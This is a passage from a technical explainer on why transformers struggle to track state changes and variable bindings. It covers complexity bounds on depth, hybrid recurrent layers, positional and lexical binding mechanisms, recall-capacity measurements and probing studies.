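Barrington's construction fails with four boxes because any two rotations of three boxes have at least two boxes in common. If X rotates boxes 1, 2 and 3 and Y rotates boxes 2, 3 and 4, the sequence X, Y, undo X, undo Y swaps box 1 with box 4 and box 2 with box 3, instead of producing another rotation. There are only three such pairs of swaps on four boxes, and carrying out two of them in either order gives the same result. If the next level of the construction uses these pairs as X and Y, all the moves cancel.

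A group is solvable if repeating this construction eventually leaves only the permutation that keeps everything in place. For four boxes, the number of permutations left falls from 24 to 12, then to 4, and finally to 1. For five boxes, it falls from 120 to 60 and stays there.

Liu and colleagues proved that four boxes are easy by showing that a fixed depth is enough for every solvable system. The failure of one construction wasn't enough to prove this. Their proof uses a classic theorem to break such a system into counters that start again after reaching a fixed number and memory cells that hold a value until something overwrites it. A single transformer layer can simulate a counter or a memory cell, and the number of components doesn't depend on T.

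Three boxes show how counting can replace following the swaps. Number the boxes 0, 1 and 2. A swap of boxes i and j moves an object from box x to box c − x, where c = i + j and all arithmetic is modulo 3 (only the remainder after division by 3 counts). This also works for the third box, which stays where it is. After T swaps, an object that started in box x is in box

c_T − c_(T−1) + c_(T−2) − … ± x

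where the last sign is plus if T is even and minus if it is odd. To evaluate this, a model only has to know whether an even or an odd number of swaps comes after each swap, and then add up the terms. Attention can compute both sums over the whole text at once, and feedforward networks can take the remainders. With four boxes, the same approach needs two more on-off counters, which depend on the results of the earlier ones.

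In Liu and colleagues' fixed-depth construction, an ordinary feedforward network must treat each possible total separately to take a remainder, so its width grows with T. A network with a periodic activation function, such as a sine, wouldn't need the extra width.

The threshold of five also depends on logarithmic precision. With a fixed number of bits, a head can't represent an equal average over an arbitrarily long text. He and colleagues therefore compare transformers of constant precision with AC0, a class like TC0 but without gates that count. Complexity theorists proved decades ago that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an even or odd number of 1s. So a model in this class can't track even two boxes whose contents keep changing places, and this conclusion needs no unproved assumption.

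### Which updates are hard

When updates overwrite a binding, as in "Ann now has the coin", one attention head can find the latest sentence about Ann if attention scores increase slightly with position in the text. The increase must be small enough that a later sentence about Bob can't outscore an earlier one about Ann. This takes one lookup, however many times Ann's object has changed, because only the latest update matters.

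Counting doesn't require the model to follow the updates in order either. If Ann repeatedly gains or loses coins, a head can attend equally to all the sentences about her and return the average change. Multiplying by the number of sentences gives the total. If some sentences also reset the count to a stated number, a first layer can compute a running total at every position, and a second can find the latest reset and subtract the total at that point from the current total.

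Counting coins in a box seems harder if the box holds at most ten, and adding a coin to a full box or taking one from an empty box changes nothing. The effect of a sentence then depends on how many coins are in the box. Liu and colleagues studied the same problem as movement along a corridor with a wall at each end. They proved that two layers are enough for a corridor of any length if the model has an additional operation that takes the maximum of several values. The model finds the latest time at which the walker must have been at a wall and counts the steps since then.

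Neither shortcut works for swaps once there are five objects. Earlier swaps still matter, because each new swap starts from the arrangement they left, and counting the swaps of each kind isn't enough, because their order also affects the result.

Copying one variable into another looks more like overwriting, since the old value disappears, but the new value doesn't appear in the instruction. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues give the Python line "a, c = c, e", which copies the old value of c into a and the value of e into c. To find the new value of a, the model has to know what c contained just before.

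With one spare variable, copying is at least as hard as swapping. A program can exchange a and b by copying a into the spare variable t, then b into a, and then t into b. Any list of swaps among five variables therefore becomes a list of copies among six, three times as long. Without the spare variable, five variables aren't enough to make copying this hard if the program copies only one at a time. The first copy that changes anything permanently erases one of the five values, leaving at most four different values, so by Liu and colleagues' theorem a fixed depth is sufficient.

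### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit on depth that doesn't depend on whether TC0 and NC1 differ. Their task is like following directions through a series of maps. The first map gives the next place for each possible starting place, and every later map gives the next place for each combination of current place and direction. If the maps are z_1 to z_L, the starting place is i_0 and the directions are w_1 to w_(L−1), the model must compute

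i_1 = z_1(i_0), i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

The text gives the maps in reverse order, then the starting place, and finally the directions.

A transformer with L + 1 layers can solve this task easily. In the first layer, the last position fetches the starting place, and each of the other L layers looks up one step. One head is enough, with a width that grows only as a power of log n. Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers fails if

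H · d · p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where d is the width of one head. Removing one layer thus means that the product of heads, width and precision has to grow as a power of n instead of a power of log n.

A model can combine two neighbouring swaps in advance, but this shortcut fails for maps because of the order of the text. Combining two maps requires knowing which direction to take, and the directions come last, where no earlier position can see them. In an encoder, a transformer in which every position can read the whole text, the model could combine the maps in pairs, and a depth of order log L would be enough.

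The proof extends the one-layer communication argument to several rounds. Each map belongs to a different person, and each layer corresponds to one round of questions and short replies. People earlier in the text forget each question as soon as they have answered it, because later text can't change the vectors at earlier positions. Chen and colleagues show that after L rounds, different sets of maps can still produce the same replies but lead to different destinations.

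This result shows only that one more layer helps. L + 1 layers solve the task, so the task is in TC0 and the result doesn't have to separate TC0 from NC1. It also limits a different quantity from the argument about five boxes. There, the load stays at 5 and the number of updates grows, whereas here the number of steps is fixed at L and the maps grow with the text.

The bound is extremely weak numerically. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. If a layer has 32 heads, 128 coordinates per head and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is 65,536, or 2^16. The formula would rule out a two-layer model of this size only for texts of at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The theorem shows that the required size must eventually grow with text length, but real two-layer models could fail on far shorter texts.

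### Adding recurrent layers

Many recent language models are hybrids, which combine ordinary attention with linear attention or other recurrent layers. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) extended the bound to such models in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*. Their models have L − 1 layers of ordinary attention, each followed by 2^(3L²) linear layers. For L = 3, that is two ordinary layers, each followed by about 134 million linear ones. These models still can't follow L maps unless the product of heads, width and precision grows as a power of n.

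This is because a linear layer passes a fixed-size state along the text, and a long map doesn't fit into it. The theorem doesn't cover hybrids with L ordinary layers. Ye and colleagues also describe the task as theoretical and say its practical implications still need testing.

Recurrent layers can help much more with swaps, since the arrangement of five boxes fits in a few bits. A classical recurrent network can keep the arrangement in its state and update it after each swap, so one layer is enough for a list of any length. But not every recurrent design can do this. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that Mamba, a widely used one, can solve only problems in TC0. Mamba's update multiplies each coordinate of the state by a separate number, and the order of these multiplications doesn't change their product.

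In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues use a recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, whose update can mix coordinates. Apart from a decay factor, the layer multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a key vector of length 1, and β is a number the layer computes from the text. Suppose the state has two slots and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, both slots end up holding the average of their contents, which destroys the binding. With β = 2, the slots swap contents. The original design keeps β below 1, but a modified version lets it approach 2, which allows a fixed number of layers to follow swaps in texts of any length.

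Merrill and colleagues then constructed a task that requires both attention and recurrent layers. The input contains a long list of bits, five variables that each point to a position in the list, and a series of swaps among the variables. After the swaps, the model must return the bit that the first variable points to. A hybrid can follow the swaps in its recurrent layers and look up the bit with attention. A transformer alone can't follow the swaps at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ. A recurrent network alone can follow them, but its fixed-size state is too small to hold the list.

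## The case that the learned code sets the limit

Tracking a long series of swaps may take more layers than a model has, but the open models that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested also lost bindings in short lists where nothing changed. Larger models did not reliably do better. Pythia models reached their limit at 3 to 6 bindings whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion, while a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached the highest load in the test.

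The limit may also come from the code that a model learned in training, meaning the particular vectors it uses to tell bindings apart. If two of these vectors are close together, the model can confuse their bindings even when most of the vector space is unused.

### A code for order

In 2024, Dai and colleagues studied how the identifiers in a list differ. They gave Llama2-7B texts that each described the contents of seven boxes and ended with a question about one box. They recorded the residual stream at the box's name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the vectors fell along one direction in the order the boxes were listed, whatever the boxes were named.

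Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. One text listed coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order. The model's original answer for the first box was "coffee". After one to six steps, its answers were "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The direction therefore influences the answer and doesn't just correlate with order. "Map" came up twice and "coat" never did, which they attribute to each place in the list occupying a range along this direction, so that a step can end in the same range or skip the next one.

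The coordinate along this direction mainly records the order in which things are mentioned, not how far into the text they appear. When Dai and colleagues put filler words before the list, every box moved to a later token position but kept its place in the list, and its coordinate hardly changed with the amount of filler. They also wrote texts in which the objects and boxes were merely scattered around, with nothing inside anything. The coordinates of the first object and the first box still matched almost as well as before, as did those of later pairs. Order of mention is enough for a simple list, where the second object belongs to the second box.

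Order also affects answers when a text describes events. Tang and colleagues took a text in which some objects are already in boxes and someone puts others in, and shuffled the sentences of each kind. When they transplanted order information from the shuffled text into the last position of the original, CodeLlama-13B named different objects.

### Three ways to find an answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested whether the order code still works in longer lists. Their lists had up to 20 groups of two or three entities, such as "Tim loves tea". They considered three mechanisms a model could use to answer "What does Tim love?"

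In the positional mechanism, the last position of the prompt contains Tim's place in the list, and the model retrieves the object at that place. In the lexical mechanism, the last position contains the name "Tim", and the model retrieves the object bound to that name in the text. In the reflexive mechanism, the last position contains a pointer to the word "tea", and the model looks for that word in the text.

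Word order makes the reflexive mechanism useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?", even though it seems circular. Because "tea" comes after "Tim", a query for "tea" has nothing to match at "Tim", but the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". The "tea" in the question can retrieve this pointer and pass it to the last position, which uses it to find "Tim".

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore constructed pairs of prompts for which the answers would differ:

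| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Altered | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the altered prompt and copied the vector at the last position, in the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, into the run on the original prompt. If the model uses the group's place in the list, the copied vector points to the second group and the answer should be "jam". If it uses the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it uses a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the copied vector has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

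The answer "pie" could also mean that the copied vector already contained the answer itself. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the altered prompt's answer with a word that did not appear in the original, such as "cod". The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the vector contained a pointer that works only if the text includes the word it points to.

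### What happens in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of a list of 20. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The other two mechanisms explained many of the remaining answers. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the first entity in a group, and the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last. In other cases, the model's answer matched none of the three predictions but usually came from a group close to the one the positional mechanism indicated.

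The pattern held for ten tasks and for nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. However, the researchers tested all nine models on only two of the tasks, and all ten tasks on only two of the models.

The positional mechanism became weaker for the middle groups as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. Linear probes for a group's position also did worse on longer lists, and the middle groups overlapped most. So the vectors themselves seem hard to tell apart, at least for a linear probe. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) similarly found that, in the same Gemma model with lists of ten groups, the positional mechanism described the model's behaviour well for the first three groups and the last, but poorly for the six in between.

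The order code is unreliable in long lists, but the other two mechanisms usually make up for it, so the 20% figure does not mean that the model gets 80% of questions about the middle wrong. In an ordinary prompt the three mechanisms indicate the same answer, whereas the copied vector makes them indicate different ones. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism match one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer those two shared. But when the name or pointer in the copied vector referred to a word missing from the text, the model had to rely on position, and its answers scattered around the indicated place.

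To work out how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's answers. It gives the answer from group i a score of

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. N is a normal curve centred on i_P with standard deviation σ, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore gives some support to neighbouring groups too, while the others support exactly one group each. The value of σ depends on the place in the list, and the lexical and reflexive weights can differ between groups.

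With 20 groups, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of the three indices. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination, fitted the formula to 70% of the results and used the rest for validation and testing. For Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, the formula's predicted distribution of answers was 95% similar to the model's on average. This score is not the share of answers the formula predicted correctly, and treating every group as equally likely scores 50%.

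A formula with only an exact positional mechanism scored 44%, worse than treating all groups alike, because it puts all its probability on one group, which is often the wrong one. A formula with all three mechanisms but an exact positional one scored 85%, and leaving out the positional mechanism gave 67%. The fit therefore depends on including position and allowing it to be blurred.

A model can also have more trouble with the same number of bindings when the groups are further apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences that introduced no new entities. The mechanisms changed little at first, but as the filler increased, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

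### Twenty points on a noisy line

A calculation illustrates why an order code would fail in the middle first. Suppose a model places K identifiers evenly on a line of length 1. When it reads one, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 shifts the reading, and the model picks the identifier nearest to the result. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured them in a language model.

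Neighbouring identifiers are 1/(K − 1) apart, so the model makes a mistake when the noise exceeds half that distance in the direction of a neighbour. Measured in standard deviations, half the distance is

s = 10 / (K − 1)

An identifier in the middle has neighbours on both sides, so the model reads it correctly with probability 2Φ(s) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. An identifier at either end has only one neighbour, so the model reads it correctly with probability Φ(s).

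| Identifiers (K) | Correct in the middle | Correct at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 73% | 87% |
| 20 | 40% | 70% |

With five identifiers, the model is nearly always right. With twenty, it does much worse in the middle of the list than at the ends, which gives the U shape that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. Most mistakes are close to the right answer. In the middle of a list of twenty, 48% of all readings land on one of the correct identifier's two neighbours.

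The model of a line is too simple because it gives an advantage only to the first and last identifiers, while the rest do equally badly. In the formula fitted to Gemma 2 2B, the positional signal gradually widens towards the middle, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* found that the first three groups all did well. The real identifiers may be closer together in the middle of the list, or the noise may be greater there.

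A line also uses space inefficiently. With the same noise, the line would have to be almost five times as long to fit twenty identifiers and let the model tell the middle ones apart about 99% of the time. But in 19 dimensions, twenty points can all be at distance 1 from each other. Half that distance is ten standard deviations of the noise, so the model would practically never confuse them. The learned code could therefore limit the number of bindings long before the width does.

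Some ordered quantities take up more than one dimension in language models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve. A curve that bends through several dimensions can be much longer than a straight line between the same endpoints, so its points can be further apart.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. The average vectors for the nine columns of a table varied almost entirely along one direction, and linear classifiers identified the column with at least 98% accuracy. The average vectors for fifteen rows varied mainly along one to four directions, depending on the model, and classifiers identified the row with only 75% to 82% accuracy. So a code with more dimensions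 isn't necessarily more readable. But a model can identify a column largely from the current token, whereas it has to combine information from different positions to identify a row, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load. Bassi and Tomar also tested only whether classifiers could read the information, not whether the models used it.

### A grid for several facts about each entity

So far each entity has had one attribute, but a text can also give a person's birthplace, current home and favourite city. A model then has to distinguish these relations as well as the people. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that two models do this with a table-like code that has one direction for the entity and another for the relation.

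They tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on short stories with three entities and four relations, or twelve facts. There were 1,000 stories in each of five subject areas. At every attribute, they recorded the residual stream in a middle layer and fitted a linear regression to predict two numbers, the entity's position in the order entities were introduced and the relation's position in the order relations were introduced. Two to five directions were enough for almost perfect predictions. When they plotted the vectors along the two best directions, the facts formed a rough grid.

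Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use this grid by moving the vectors at the attributes to different points on it. The model's score for an attribute was highest when its vector lay in the cell for its own entity and relation, and fell as the vector moved away. Strong changes within the grid's subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while changes in random directions had little or no effect.

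They also changed the indices in the question itself. A typical question paired Sean with Perm, where he lives, and asked what goes with Jose, so the model had to infer the relation from the example. Shifting the example's vector by one place along the relation direction lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of Jose's attribute for the next relation. Shifting the vector at "Jose" along the entity direction instead raised the score of the next person's attribute.

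A grid can hold more facts than a line at the same level of noise. In the invented example above, with twelve identifiers on one line, about 64% of readings in the middle would be correct. If the identifiers were arranged in a 3 × 4 grid with sides of length 1 and the same noise in each direction, about 99.9% of readings would be correct even for the inner cells. If a model can distinguish m points on a line, it can distinguish roughly m² cells on a grid.

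The grid helps only when the text gives several facts about each person. If twenty people each have one object, all the facts use the same relation, so the people still need twenty places along the entity direction.

Real grids are also uneven. Dai and colleagues found that facts with similar relations, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, had similar vectors in this subspace, while facts about jobs a person disliked had more distant ones. Similar relations should therefore be easier to confuse, but the researchers did not test how this affects capacity. Their stories had at most twelve facts, so the experiments show what kind of code the models use but not how many facts it can hold.

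### Why training produces a poor code

Even if confusion between identifiers explains why a model fails, it doesn't explain why the model learned such a crude code. Limited width or depth may be the reason.

Every extra direction that identifiers use can interfere with something else in the residual stream, while a single direction for order takes up very little space. If training produced a single direction for that reason, the model fails because its identifiers are too close together, but the underlying cause is limited width. Consistent with this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism became more effective with model size in the Qwen family. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that capacity, measured from the full recall curves, increased with parameter count among models of up to 3 billion parameters. The flat results for Pythia are harder to explain this way, since the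 larger Pythia models are also wider.

Depth could matter too, because some kinds of lookup need more steps. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the reflexive information stored at the entities mattered in layers 6 to 12, and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19. They suggest that the reflexive mechanism starts earlier because the word in the question must first retrieve the pointer. When they blocked attention from that word to the positions holding the pointer, accuracy fell to 6%. The lexical mechanism doesn't need this step, and blocking attention from the question word to the answer left accuracy at 86%. A shallower model might have too few layers for the extra step and would then have to depend more on order.

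Training data also seem to shape the code when the architecture stays the same. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on prompts with two entity-attribute pairs and a question about one of the entities. They then swapped the identifiers and measured how often the model gave the other entity's attribute. It did so 100% of the time when any word could serve as either an entity or an attribute in training. The rate was 44% when each word had only one of these roles, and 23% when the vocabulary had only five words. With less varied data, the models apparently relied more on the particular words and less on a general code for binding.

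Li and Webb also trained a network without attention on the varied data, and swapping its identifiers changed the answer just as reliably. This shows that such a code doesn't depend on the transformer's architecture. But the models had only two pairs to keep apart and more than enough width to do it, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model has to distinguish twenty pairs.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to compare a model trained only on text with models also trained on images, testing them with up to eight objects. In the final layer, the text-only model relied almost exclusively on position, while the image-trained models mainly matched content. Since all the models answered questions in text, the difference suggests that training can replace a positional code with a more precise one. Lindqvist and Orvieto's linear attention models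 likewise improved at recall when training rewarded it more strongly, even though their state size stayed the same.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training models on the same lists of twenty or more bindings, varying width and depth independently, and measuring how far apart the identifiers are. If the identifiers spread out only in wider models, the order code would result from limited width. If they spread out at a fixed width and depth once the training data contain longer lists, the poor code would result from the data rather than the architecture.

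## When recall fails, is the fact lost or only not found?

A model that can't name Bob's object, a map, may have lost the link between the two, or it may have stored the link properly and failed to find it. Fixing the first problem requires a better way of writing facts, and fixing the second requires better queries.

The theories about width and about positions predict different failures. If interference in a shared vector sets the limit, probes should fail on the same questions as the model, and errors should be most common where stored vectors overlap. If each fact keeps its own position in the cache, a probe should still find the right answer in a long list, and a better query should let the model retrieve it.

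### How recall falls as the list grows

The thresholds of 3 to 24 bindings come from a preprint by Ravulapalli and Chadha of Efficient Computation, a small company. It was awaiting peer review when they released it. Each prompt lists K entities, each followed by an action word, and then asks for one entity's action word. Some prompts have unrelated filler between the list and the question.

One of the 30 models tested couldn't recall even a single binding and was excluded. Among the other 29, the training recipe seemed to matter more than size. The median threshold was 3 for models with recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones, although both groups ranged from 3 to 24. In the Pythia series, the thresholds from the smallest model to the largest were 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4. In the Qwen2.5 series, they were 3, 10, at least 24, and 16 for models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

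Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured full recall curves for twelve models of up to 3 billion parameters, with up to 64 bindings. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's results and calculated K50, the load at which recall falls halfway from its single-binding level to chance. For a model with P parameters, the best fit was

K50 = c · P^0.82

where c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters thus raises K50 by about 77%. The fit had an R² of 0.73 and used eleven models, because the twelfth did not fall halfway within the test.

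Ravulapalli and Chadha found this formula after seeing the data, and they say it still needs a replication planned in advance. The eleven models belong to only four families, and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. The formula may also fail for larger models. It would give a 16-fold increase between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, but Pythia's threshold rose from 3 to 4. The two sets of measurements also sometimes disagree about the same model. For example, OPT-1.3B had a threshold of 10 in the larger survey but a K50 of 38.

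Small models can learn the task if they train on it directly. A transformer with 5 million parameters reached about 3.7 bindings, close to the threshold of the largest Pythia model. The comparison is loose, because the 3.7 comes from the share of training runs that succeeded at each load, but it suggests that parameter count isn't what limits Pythia to four bindings. Among the runs that succeeded, doubling the load multiplied the number of training steps by four to six.

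### Getting every binding right

All these figures describe answers to one question about a random entity, but many tasks need several bindings at once. A program with twenty variables may give the wrong result if a model retrieves the wrong value for any of them.

Suppose that a model recalls each of twenty bindings correctly 99% of the time. If the errors never coincide, their probabilities add up to 20%, and the model gets all twenty right only 80% of the time. If the errors always coincide, the figure is 99%. Independent errors give 0.99^20, or about 82%. In general, if p_j is the probability of recalling binding j,

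max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − p_j)) ≤ probability that all are right ≤ smallest p_j

Single-question recall therefore overstates how reliably a model can use the whole list. A model that recalls each of twenty bindings 95% of the time may never recall all twenty correctly at once, and if its errors are independent, it will do so only 36% of the time. Recalling each binding 99.95% of the time is enough to guarantee that all twenty are correct at least 99% of the time.

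An average can also hide one weak binding. If a model always recalls nineteen bindings and recalls the twentieth 80% of the time, its average is still 99%, but it gets the whole list right only 80% of the time. Such a gap is plausible because recall depends on an entity's place in the list.

Ravulapalli and Chadha derived these bounds but did not measure joint recall. K50 is a particularly poor guide to joint recall because, at that load, a model answers only about half of single questions correctly. The chance that it gets every binding right is therefore at most about one half, and probably far lower.

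### What filler can damage

Filler after the list makes recall much worse. With eight bindings, median recall across eight models was 0.54 without filler and 0.20 with 256 tokens of it. In the twelve models with full curves, the same amount of filler lowered recall of a single binding by a median of 0.14, and by 0.54 in Pythia-410M.

Whether filler also reduces capacity depends on how K50 is defined. K50 fell to a median of 54% of its original value when "halfway" was measured from each model's single-binding recall without filler, but only to 96% when it was measured from single-binding recall with filler. The second definition doesn't count any damage from filler that affects recall of one binding as much as recall of twenty.

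Neither figure shows whether the model lost the bindings or failed to find them. In the recall formula of Ravulapalli and Chadha, only the product of s (retention) and a (access) affects the score. More trials or more loads don't help, because each new point on the curve has its own unknown s and a.

In an ordinary transformer, however, filler after the list can't lower s, because the keys and values cached for the list are the same with or without the filler. The whole decline must come from a, which covers everything from forming the query to producing the answer.

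The median scores roughly show the size of this effect. After allowing for correct guesses, recall of 0.54 gives an s · a of 0.52, and recall of 0.20 gives 0.17. For a model with these scores, access would have become about a third as likely, with no loss of stored information.

The same reasoning applies to bindings that come after the one in question. Earlier bindings, however, can affect the vector at "map" when the model computes it. For instance, a model may give Bob an identifier too close to one it has already used. An ordinary transformer can therefore lose a binding only when first writing it. Recurrent layers and compressed caches can also lose it later.

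### Interference from overwritten values

A model can mistake an old value of an attribute for the current one, whereas filler contains nothing it could mistake for the answer. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this kind of interference with lists of 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 values in turn, with the keys in random order, and the model had to give the latest value of every key. The load stayed at 46 while the number of updates grew.

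A single attention head can in theory find the latest value, however many came before it. Yet accuracy fell in all the models, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values per key. Almost all the medium-sized models scored 0% with 400 values, while the largest still did fairly well. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same key. As interference grew, these errors shifted from values just before the latest one to values further back, and under the heaviest interference the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

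Longer lists also mean longer texts, so Wang and Sun ran another test that kept the length fixed and varied only the number of keys in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two keys, but its accuracy was below 5% for 46. This suggests that the values were available but the model had trouble retrieving many of them. However, the prompt named the relevant keys before the list as well as after it, so the model may have encoded the list differently depending on how many keys it was asked about.

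Telling the models to forget the old values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points with 100 values per key, and errors began to cluster just before the instruction. Wang and Sun found that it worked much better to insert a fake exchange, with a question about the values so far, an invented answer, and a request to track the values that followed. With this addition, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per key as it had done with 30 to 45. The old values were still in the text, but the model apparently gave them less weight.

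In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models the same kind of list and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Other values of the same key made up 56% of the errors on the latest value, while 51% of the errors on the first value were failures to give any value.

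Chattaraj and Raj compare the missing first values to memories that new information has overwritten. In an ordinary transformer, the 299 later values can't overwrite the first one, because they leave the vectors at its position unchanged. If the tested models use ordinary attention throughout, the drop from 94% to 25% is entirely a failure to find or use information that is still in the cache. Their use of ordinary attention is an assumption, because the developers of several of these models haven't published their architectures.

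The number of parameters explained 49% of the variation in how well models remembered first values, but only 6% for latest values, and the 6% was not statistically significant. Wang and Sun had found a clearer benefit of size for latest values in a smaller set of models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. A general limit on storage does not easily explain such differences between models.

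### Overlap and position

A fact could still be lost when the model first stores it. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested one way this might happen, in which the vectors of different entities overlap so much that the model confuses them. Across their 29 models, thresholds were higher where the entity vectors spread over more dimensions (r = 0.64) and lower where they overlapped more (r = −0.52). But the models came from only ten families, and when the researchers treated each family as a unit, the evidence that older and newer models differed in these measures became weak.

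They then tried to predict which questions a model would get wrong, using the entity's place in the list and the overlap between its vector and those of the other entities. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Across the seven models tested, position alone gave values from 0.59 to 0.84, and adding overlap barely changed them (by −0.0005 to +0.0048). Overlap did not explain which wrong answers the models gave either. In 12% to 19% of wrong answers, the models gave the action word of the entity with the most similar vector, compared with 20% expected by chance.

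This is evidence against overlapping entity vectors as the cause, but it doesn't show that the bindings were intact. An entity's place in the list could affect both how well the model stores the binding and how easily it finds it. The blurred order code that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found alongside the name and pointer mechanisms is compatible with either explanation.

The vectors also can't show whether the model has kept the link, because Ravulapalli and Chadha took them from the entity's own token, before the action word had appeared. As expected, a classifier identified the entity from these vectors every time but identified its action word only 2% to 5% of the time (chance was 4%). Such a vector could contain a good address even if the model attached nothing to it.

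Even the overlap measurements are uncertain. In seven of the eight models examined more closely, place in the list accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the raw vectors, which were therefore almost parallel. After the researchers subtracted the average vector for each place, the mean squared cosine between entities was below 0.01 in all eight. The comparison of 29 models gave much larger overlaps, with medians of 0.39 for older models and 0.18 for newer ones, but the researchers no longer have the script that produced those figures, so it is unclear how much of the overlap was due to position.

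### Correct information behind wrong answers

The last position of the prompt is a better place to look, because it comes after the binding and the question. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, trained linear probes there to identify the right action word. They used eight bindings and 64 random filler tokens, and tested the probes on prompts that were not used to train them or choose the layer.

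Two of the 16 models made too few errors to analyse. In the other 14, the probe gave the right answer on about 32% of the questions that the model got wrong. Picking one of the eight listed action words at random would give 12.5%. If the probe guesses at random whenever it can't read the binding, it could read the binding in about 22% of the model's errors. The probe's accuracy on these questions ranged from 65% for OPT-1.3B to below chance for the weakest models.

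When the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the entity in the question, the probe's output tended to change to the new entity's action word. This suggests that the probe was not simply detecting which words were in the list.

They also tested whether this information could correct the model. Whenever the model and the probe disagreed, they shifted the vector at the last position from the model's answer towards the probe's, without using the correct answers to the test questions. With six bindings and 256 filler tokens, average accuracy across eight models rose by 17 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

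The method didn't work equally well on every model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved only from 25% to 29%. Even when the researchers shifted its vector towards the known correct answer, they repaired only 18% of its errors. The intervention also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, because the probe makes mistakes.

On the questions where the probe succeeded, and not by luck, attention had already brought the fact to the last position, but the model still gave another answer. The model had found the fact but did not use it. The factor a in the recall formula therefore includes both finding the binding and using it.

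The probe's failures are harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information stored in another format, and the binding may remain at its original position without reaching the last one. Ravulapalli and colleagues also found that when a later instruction replaced a binding, the probe was close to chance on the questions Pythia-1.4B got wrong. In those cases, it is unclear whether the right information ever reached the last position.

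### Interference when the model uses an item

The N-back task, a test from psychology, more clearly separates finding an item from using it. A participant sees a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. This requires remembering which letter appeared at which place. People do worse as N increases and often mistake lures for matches. Lures are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong distance.

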